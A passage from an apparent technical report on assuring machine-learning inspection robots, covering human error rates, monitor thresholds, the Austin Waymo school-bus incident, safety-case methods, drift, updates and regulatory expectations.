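People also affect the monitor when they install and adjust it. Swain and Guttmann describe a technician who calibrates three instruments with the same test equipment and has a 1 percent chance of setting that equipment up wrongly. If that happens, the technician miscalibrates the first instrument without noticing. When the second also seems to need a change, the technician has a 90 percent chance of becoming suspicious. If the technician doesn't, the second and third instruments are miscalibrated too. The chance of miscalibrating all three is therefore 0.01 × 0.1, or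 one in 1,000. If the three errors were independent and each had a 1 percent chance, the chance of all three would be one in a million.

A wrong setting is a greater risk with the robots than with those instruments, because a technician can copy one wrong threshold to all ten robots at once. If the monitors ran at the 1 percent false-alarm setting by mistake, they would miss 27 wrong verdicts per shift instead of 10. The only visible sign would be a drop in requests from 585 to 172, and busy supervisors might welcome that drop rather than report it.

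Regular checks limit how long such an error lasts. In another of the handbook's examples, a worker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving a coolant valve in the wrong position after a quarterly test and not correcting it. Two monthly checks between tests, each with a 5 percent chance of missing the error, cut the average share of time that the coolant is unavailable from 0.001 to 0.0004. The site could check its monitors similarly by running a fixed set of pictures through them and counting the flags.

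### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped, requested help from a person and then acted on that person's wrong answer. The fullest public account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus was stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms, the hinged stop signs on its side, were extended. The road has two through-lanes in each direction, with no barrier between the two directions, and Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying these signals. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry.

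The empty Waymo car came from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus on the Waymo car's side of the road. The agent, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind followed it. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and there was no crash.

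| Reported so far | Still open |
|---|---|
| The car stopped, then asked about the bus | Why the car needed to ask |
| The agent answered "No" while the bus was signalling | What the agent could see, how clearly and for how long |
| The car then passed the bus | Whether it compared the answer with its own sensor data |
| Six vehicles passed and none crashed | The probable cause |

NTSB describes even the left-hand column as preliminary. Some press reports claim more than NTSB does. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that the passing traffic prompted the car's query, whereas NTSB gives only the order of events.

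The agent's answer was wrong, but calling it "human error" doesn't explain why. The question combined two others, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, and "No" could answer either. The published facts also fit two explanations of the car's part. It may have misread the signals itself, in which case person and machine made the same mistake, possibly from the same pictures, and the remedy is better information. Or it may have read them correctly and followed the agent's answer anyway, in which case the remedy is a rule that keeps the car where it is when the two disagree.

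Waymo had already recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 because some of them slowed or stopped for school buses and then drove on. It attributed this to a software issue. The NTSB later added an incident of 25 March 2026 to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

On 9 November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

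By early December 2026, the NTSB had not published a probable cause. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported that the investigation was expected to take 12 to 14 months from January. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman wrote that it could take up to 24 months and warned against anticipating the result.

The case also gives no error probability for the agents, because Waymo hasn't published how many questions about school buses they answer or what share they get wrong. Waymo told CBS News that its cars handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week, and more safely than human drivers. Koopman's rough estimate is that the cars commit perhaps ten times as many violations as people do. Neither figure separates the agents' errors from the cars' other errors.

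### Doubts about the numbers

Human reliability analysis has always been short of data. Swain and Guttmann acknowledged that much of their handbook was judgement and called its use for unusual operating conditions highly speculative. Bell and Williams searched some 25,000 papers and other sources for evidence on HEART's conditions and found 180 papers that met their standard. They judged 32 of the 38 conditions fit for purpose, but these include some for which they found no new evidence either way, and Williams had developed HEART himself. Their figure for the effect of superfluous team members is partly based on a study of driving tests, in which candidates failed 1.29 times as often with another candidate in the car.

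Better data is coming from nuclear simulators, through programmes such as SACADA in the United States and HuREX in South Korea, but it will be of little use for predicting errors by people who judge robots' pictures. The inspection site hardly needs it once the robots are running. Supervisors see 90 real obstacles per shift, and a wrong release usually ends in a bumper contact that the robot records. After ten shifts, the site could replace the estimate of 0.076 with a measured figure accurate to about 2 percentage points, which would already include the effect of the shared picture. Published tables are most useful before service starts, and for tasks that happen too rarely to measure, such as driving a stuck robot out by hand.

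A more awkward objection is that analysts disagree. In a European benchmark exercise reported in 1989, teams estimated very different probabilities for the same task. One cause is that analysts divide tasks differently. If an analyst treated finding the object, identifying it and choosing the answer as three separate tasks, each with an error probability of 0.076, the chance of at least one error would be 21 percent. That change is as large as moving from zero to moderate dependence, and it comes only from how the analyst divided the task.

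Bell and Williams answer that validation studies found HEART's results broadly in line with known data. Swain and Guttmann made the more modest claim that their probabilities should be good enough to compare designs and to make rough comparisons between plants. Comparison is the more defensible use. For example, if a lamp removes the effect of poor images, HEART predicts that wrong releases will fall by almost half, whether the base figure is 0.02 or 0.04. If a safety case depends on the absolute number, two analysts should estimate it separately, and the safety case should include both results.

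The older tables also leave out conditions that matter with learned components. HEART has no entry for trusting a machine too much. The nearest is probably a mismatch between perceived and real risk, with a maximum effect of 4. Applied in full, it would raise the supervisor's error probability to 0.30 and the total to 37 wrong moves per shift, but nobody has shown that 4 is the right number for over-trust. Adelard's 2021 report for ONR adds that operators who do not feel in control of a new system may be under more stress. It also warns against relying on simulators to fill the gap, because many simulators built for machine learning were not designed for safety-critical work.

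Newer methods, such as the general-purpose Integrated Human Event Analysis System that NRC published in 2021, deal with part of this. The analyst asks how a first failure changes the context of later actions, rather than just picking one of five levels. The method covers human actions, but the same question applies to the robots. A wrong "path clear" on the screen changes the context of the supervisor's answer, which is another reason to ask for that answer first.

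## Building the safety case and checking it in service

The site now has test results for the network, a threshold for the monitor, a staffing plan and an estimate of about 17 wrong moves a shift. A safety case has to combine these into one argument that the robots are safe enough to use, and someone has to keep that argument valid as the plant, the network and the staff change.

### From separate evidence to one argument

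A safety case starts with a top claim about the whole system when it is used for a stated purpose in a stated place. Engineers break this claim into sub-claims until each is small enough to support with evidence, such as a test result. Assumptions connect each level of claims to the one above, so if an assumption is false, the top claim can be false even when every sub-claim is true.

In its sandbox project on nuclear uses of AI, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) built a mock safety case on three claims: the requirements are sufficiently defined, the system meets them initially, and it will meet them in the future. A test report supports only the second claim.

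The University of York publishes two methods for writing such cases. AMLAS, from Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, covers the learned component. It starts from safety requirements that engineers have already derived for the whole system and has six stages:

1. Define the component's role and the setting in which it will work.
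2. Translate the system's requirements into requirements for the component. "Do not hit anything" might become "detect any object over 10 centimetres high within 2.5 metres".
3. Show that the data suit those requirements.
4. Justify how developers trained the model.
5. Test the model on inputs it has not seen.
6. Check that it still meets the system's requirements once installed.

Each stage comes with an argument pattern, a template that developers fill in with their own evidence. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, stress that a safety claim differs from a performance claim. An error rate of 1 percent is little evidence of safety until somebody establishes what the robot does when the component's output is wrong.

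An AMLAS case covers one component, so it cannot show that a supervisor is trained, alert or free to answer. Those claims belong in the case for the whole system, which the second method covers: *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026). SACE divides the top claim into safe operation inside the operating domain and safe operation outside it. Developers have to show that the machine recognises the boundary, usually with a margin. For example, a drone that can fly safely in winds of up to 15 kilometres an hour might treat 12 as its limit.

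SACE lists five difficulties with handing control to a person: the time needed, the tedium of monitoring, lost skills, the risk of overriding a machine that was behaving safely, and confusion over who is in charge. It cites a figure of about 35 seconds for a driver to regain stable steering, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels almost 490 metres. However, the list is in an explanatory note and is not itself a requirement, which SACE would mark with the word "shall".

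SACE also focuses on a single machine and stops before operation begins, so it does not cover ten robots that share three supervisors for years. *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (SASWG, 2024) leaves staff competence to the organisation. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021), written for Britain's defence research laboratory, provides argument templates for both deployment and operation. A site that follows AMLAS and SACE will still have to write most of its claims about supervisors and staffing itself.

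### A claim tree for the inspection robots

A short version for the disused plant might look like this.

The safety case's top claim is that, in the listed corridors, the ten robots move towards an obstacle no more than 30 times a shift, and that none of these moves causes anything worse than light contact.

- **Component:** at most 100 of 10,000 "path clear" verdicts are wrong.
  - Evidence: tests on pictures from the plant, weighted by condition.
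  - Assumption: wet floors and dark corridors are no more common than in the weighting.
- **Monitor:** it flags at least 90 of those 100.
  - Evidence: recall measured separately for each kind of failure.
  - Assumption: failures in service resemble those in the test.
- **Supervisor:** supervisors wrongly release no more than 21 percent of the flagged robots that face an obstacle.
  - Evidence: a trial with pictures that the network had misread.
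  - Assumption: supervisors are as careful on shift as in the trial.
- **Staffing:** three supervisors on duty can answer without hurrying.
  - Evidence: the queue calculation and a simulator trial.
  - Assumption: requests seldom arrive all at once.
- **Bumper:** contact at working speed stops the robot and damages nothing.
  - Evidence: contact tests.
  - Assumption, **the weakest in the tree:** whatever the network misses is something the bumper can touch.

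The limits allow the monitor to miss 10 wrong verdicts and the supervisors to release up to 19 more robots, for a total of up to 29. The staffing claim supports the supervisor claim because people who hurry make more mistakes.

The bumper's assumption is the weakest because a missing floor grating makes it false. If the network classifies the hole as clear floor and the monitor accepts that classification, no supervisor is alerted, and the bumper touches nothing before the robot falls in. Doubt about the supervisors matters less. Even if they released half the robots facing an obstacle, the resulting 55 light touches per shift would exceed the limit but would also show up in the log within days. The site could add a range sensor that points at the floor, or close the corridors that have removable gratings.

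### What to record in service

The claim that the system will keep meeting its requirements needs evidence from service, most of which can come from ordinary logs. The limits below are illustrative.

| Record | Expected | Review if |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence of each verdict, and whether it was right | 99 of 100 right at a confidence of 0.99 | A gap opens in any one condition |
| Requests per shift, by corridor | 585 in total | The number leaves its usual range, upwards or downwards |
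| Requests that wait over 2 minutes | 2 per shift | More than 10 in a shift |
| Wrong releases, found by audit and planted pictures | At most 21 percent of real obstacles | Any month exceeds the limit |
| Bumper contacts, with the verdict before each | 17 to 29 per shift | More than 30, or several in one place |

Each limit needs a named person responsible for it and an action agreed in advance, such as closing a corridor. Otherwise, staff at a busy site will probably delay acting to wait for another week of data.

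To check calibration, a site needs to compare confidence with outcome on a random sample of all verdicts, or on samples of flagged and accepted verdicts weighted by the size of each group. Supervisors establish the right answer only for flagged verdicts, and just 85 percent of those verdicts are right, so checking them alone would make the network look badly overconfident. It would look underconfident if the site checked only accepted verdicts, of which 99.9 percent are right.

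### Finding failures that nobody flagged

About ten of the 9,415 verdicts that the monitor accepts in a shift are wrong. One of the uses in ONR's sandbox has the same problem of accepting wrong verdicts. A learned component would sort X-rays of welds into "cleared" and "with unacceptable defect". A radiographer would examine every X-ray in the second group but review the cleared ones only periodically, even though any missed defects would be among them.

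Suppose the inspection site audits 100 randomly chosen accepted verdicts each shift, which takes 100 minutes of staff time. After 30 shifts, the audit will have found about three errors. If the monitor's misses had tripled to 30 a shift, the audit would have found nine or ten. If seven errors triggered a review, the site would catch the tripling 84 percent of the time and have a false alarm in about 4 percent of 30-shift periods in which misses had not increased.

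The audit therefore detects a large deterioration, but only after a month. Some other checks take less work and give results sooner. If one robot reports "path clear" and another reports an obstacle at the same spot a minute later, software can send both pictures to a person. It can also compare accepted verdicts with the range sensor's record after the shift. Auditors could take extra pictures from dark corridors and from verdicts just above the threshold, as long as some of the sample stays random to catch confident mistakes, which fall in neither group.

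### Drift

Engineers use the term drift when conditions change while the network stays the same. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 136 papers, articles and other works on monitoring learned components in service, and distinguishes three kinds of drift. The examples come from the invented plant.

| Kind of drift | What changes | In the disused plant |
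|---|---|---|
| Data drift | The inputs | A leaking roof makes more floors wet |
| Label drift | How often each answer occurs | Demolition leaves more debris in the corridors |
| Concept drift | The right answer for a given input | Plastic sheeting that used to cover sound floor now covers holes |

Label drift makes a network's confidence miscalibrated even when no image looks unusual. Suppose obstacles become three times as common and the network still misses the same share of them. The odds that a "path clear" output is wrong rise from 1 to 99 to about 3 to 99, so only about 97 percent of the outputs given with 0.99 confidence are now correct.

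Naveed and colleagues note that the right answers are often unavailable in service, so engineers monitor changes in the inputs and outputs instead of measuring the error rate. These changes can reveal the leak and perhaps the debris, but not the holes under the sheeting, because the pictures and the network's answers stay the same. Only an audit, an accident or a conversation with the people who laid the sheeting would reveal the holes.

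### Retraining and updates

One response to drift is to let the network keep learning in use. Adelard points out in its *Characterisation* report that somebody would then have to show that every possible change in behaviour is safe, which is probably infeasible in most cases. The practical alternative is for engineers to update the network occasionally and test each update before release.

Updating the model changes its confidence scores as well as its predictions. The old threshold may flag far more or far fewer pictures than before, so engineers have to recalibrate the scores and choose a new threshold.

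An update also changes which errors the supervisors should expect. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Gagan Bansal, Besmira Nushi and colleagues found that making a system more accurate can make the person and the system perform worse together, if the update introduces errors where the person had learned to trust the system. Suppose the robots' new network makes 80 errors a shift instead of 100, but 50 of them are of a new kind, in dim corridors. The monitor still flags 90 percent of each kind, but supervisors wrongly release 7.6 percent of the familiar cases and 21 percent of the new ones.

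| | Old network | New network |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts | 100 | 80 |
| Missed by the monitor | 10 | 8 |
| Wrongly released, familiar errors | 7 | 2 |
| Wrongly released, new errors | 0 | 9 |
| **Wrong moves per shift** | **17** | **19** |

The better network produces more wrong moves until the supervisors learn its habits. A site can limit the damage with a fixed procedure for updates:

1. Run the new version in shadow mode, in which it processes live pictures but controls nothing.
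2. Recalibrate its confidence and choose a new threshold.
3. Collect the pictures that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong.
4. Train supervisors on those pictures.
5. Switch over one robot first, and keep the old version ready.

ONR's sandbox report recommends an impact assessment in proportion to each change, to decide how much the site must revalidate. In the claim tree, a new screen layout affects the supervisor claim, and an extra robot affects staffing. A new camera affects the component and the monitor, and possibly the supervisors if the pictures look different. The site also needs to be told about changes that others make. ONR wants supply contracts to provide for secure, traceable updates, and it holds the site legally accountable whatever the contract says.

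### Estimating failure by situation with CUBICS

*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, August 2026) keeps a separate estimate for each situation, such as "foggy, at dawn". It also records how often each situation occurs and combines these estimates and frequencies into an overall figure for the safety case.

For a situation with *r* successes and *s* failures, the method calculates

belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2)

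disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

The estimated chance of success is the belief plus half the uncertainty. With no data, uncertainty is 1 and the estimate is 0.5. If the situation itself is in doubt, for instance when there is an 80 percent chance that it is raining, the software credits 0.8 of the result to rain and 0.2 to dry weather.

Herd and colleagues first tried the method on an imaginary detector with a known failure rate in each of eight situations. After 5,000 simulated cycles, the estimates were close to the true rates, with wider margins for rare situations. The simulation always supplied the current situation to the software, so the trial tested the method's arithmetic more than its use in practice.

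They then applied CUBICS to a current object detector and 10,000 road pictures labelled by weather and time of day. The figures are for people in the pictures.

| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated chance of finding a person | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
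| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The pooled figure looks precise but doesn't show the lower figure for fog. Combining the separate estimates gives the same overall figure of 0.653, but with 21 times the uncertainty, because some situations have little data. For fog, Herd and colleagues suggest either restricting use or testing more. Restriction seems better, because even 22 cases are enough to put the true figure for fog between about 0.10 and 0.44, well below the one for clear weather.

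Mislabelled situations are a more serious weakness than Herd and colleagues acknowledge. They deliberately moved clear-weather results into the foggy group and concluded that such errors blur the differences between situations without making the estimates overconfident. But by their own formula, adding a tenth of the clear-weather results would raise the foggy estimate from 0.25 to 0.63 and cut its uncertainty from 0.083 to 0.004, so the estimate would be both wrong and overconfident.

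CUBICS also never discounts old evidence. Suppose the inspection robots have logged 100,000 verdicts with 1 percent wrong when a lens clouds over and the error rate rises to 5 percent. After another 10,000 verdicts, the cumulative error rate is still only 1.4 percent. The site could count recent shifts separately and restart the count with each new version of the network. Two other limits are harder to remove. Each added condition multiplies the number of situations, leaving many with almost no verdicts, and the overall figure excludes situations that nobody thought to define.

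The method's main advantage for the plant is that when more floors are wet, engineers can update the wet-floor share and recalculate the component claim without new tests.

### What regulators now ask for

ONR's sandbox project found no fundamental reason why the proposed uses would be incompatible with British nuclear regulation. In its April 2026 report, ONR stated that the findings are not a formal regulatory position. Whether a particular system is acceptable will depend on its design and the evidence for it.

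The proposed uses show what such evidence might be. The weld inspection system has to meet the existing industry standard, which requires showing with 95 percent confidence that it has at least a 90 percent chance of detecting a serious defect. Even with no misses, that takes 29 test defects. Good manufacturing makes real defects scarce, so developers may need artificial ones. In another use, a network would pick out particular items of nuclear waste, and a separate radiation detector would check them. The new system has to match people, who send no waste to the wrong place. The network is currently about 80 percent accurate, so the safety case will depend heavily on the radiation detector.

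ONR's report says a safety case should also consider whether staff will lose skills, in the short or long term, as they rely on the system. It adds that a site can relax some of the extra controls used in early operation as it gains experience. The inspection site, for example, might begin by requiring a supervisor to approve every move in the dark corridors.

Adelard's updated *Route Map* sorts systems into four groups, which it would like industry to tackle roughly in order:

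- systems with minimal effect on safety
- safety-related systems that conventional monitors and limits can contain
- safety-related systems that are hard to monitor but can fail without serious harm, for example because they have a safe state
- safety-critical systems, under tight constraints.

The inspection robots could belong to the second or the third group. If the safety case relies on the brakes, the bumper and a range sensor, conventional equipment limits the effects of the network's errors. If it relies on the network's own confidence score, no conventional equipment checks the network's output, and the robots belong with the systems that are hard to monitor. Adelard thinks the nuclear industry is still early in the first of three phases of the work, and recommends proving methods on systems with limited control before using them on fully autonomous ones.

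In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, which covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. The paper treats human factors as a building block alongside assurance of the learning process. EASA also expects training to cover what users should do when monitoring detects low confidence or conditions outside the operating domain. In November 2025, it began consulting on more formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

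### Whether a number for confidence means anything

Safety engineers also use "confidence" to mean how sure they are of a claim, as in "95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000". They disagree about whether a safety case should contain such numbers.

A safety case that leaves out doubts about its claims can hide most of the risk. Suppose a site is 90 percent confident that a detector is wrong less than once in 1,000 verdicts, but knows nothing about its error rate if that claim is false. In the worst case, the detector would then always be wrong, so the chance of an error on the next verdict is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1, or about one in ten. Nearly all of that risk comes from the 10 percent doubt. Adelard lists the effect of such doubt on claims of dependability as a subject for research. Herd and colleagues argue that explicit uncertainty also shows engineers where to test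 next.

The objection is that many of the numbers are judgements that look like measurements. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed proposed methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments. They showed that the methods can produce implausible results and found little evidence that engineers could trust them. Even combining a few confidence figures is difficult. If the site is 95 percent confident in each of the robots' five sub-claims, its confidence that all five are true is 77 percent if the doubts are independent. It could be as low as 75 percent, or as high as 95 percent if all five sub-claims share the same doubt. The site has no data to show which figure is right.

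SACE uses written arguments instead. At marked points in the safety case, developers explain why they trust an item such as the list of hazards. Herd and colleagues accept a mixture as well, and note that nobody normally has, or needs, complete statistics for a whole system.

A mixture of numerical and qualitative claims seems right for the inspection robots. The site can count wrong verdicts, missed failures and wrong releases, so claims about them should include numbers with margins. It cannot count the hazards missing from its list, so a percentage there would only be an opinion, and multiplying it by the measured figures would make the whole result look measured. The missing grating is in the tree because someone asked what a bumper cannot detect, and calculating confidence would not have prompted that question.
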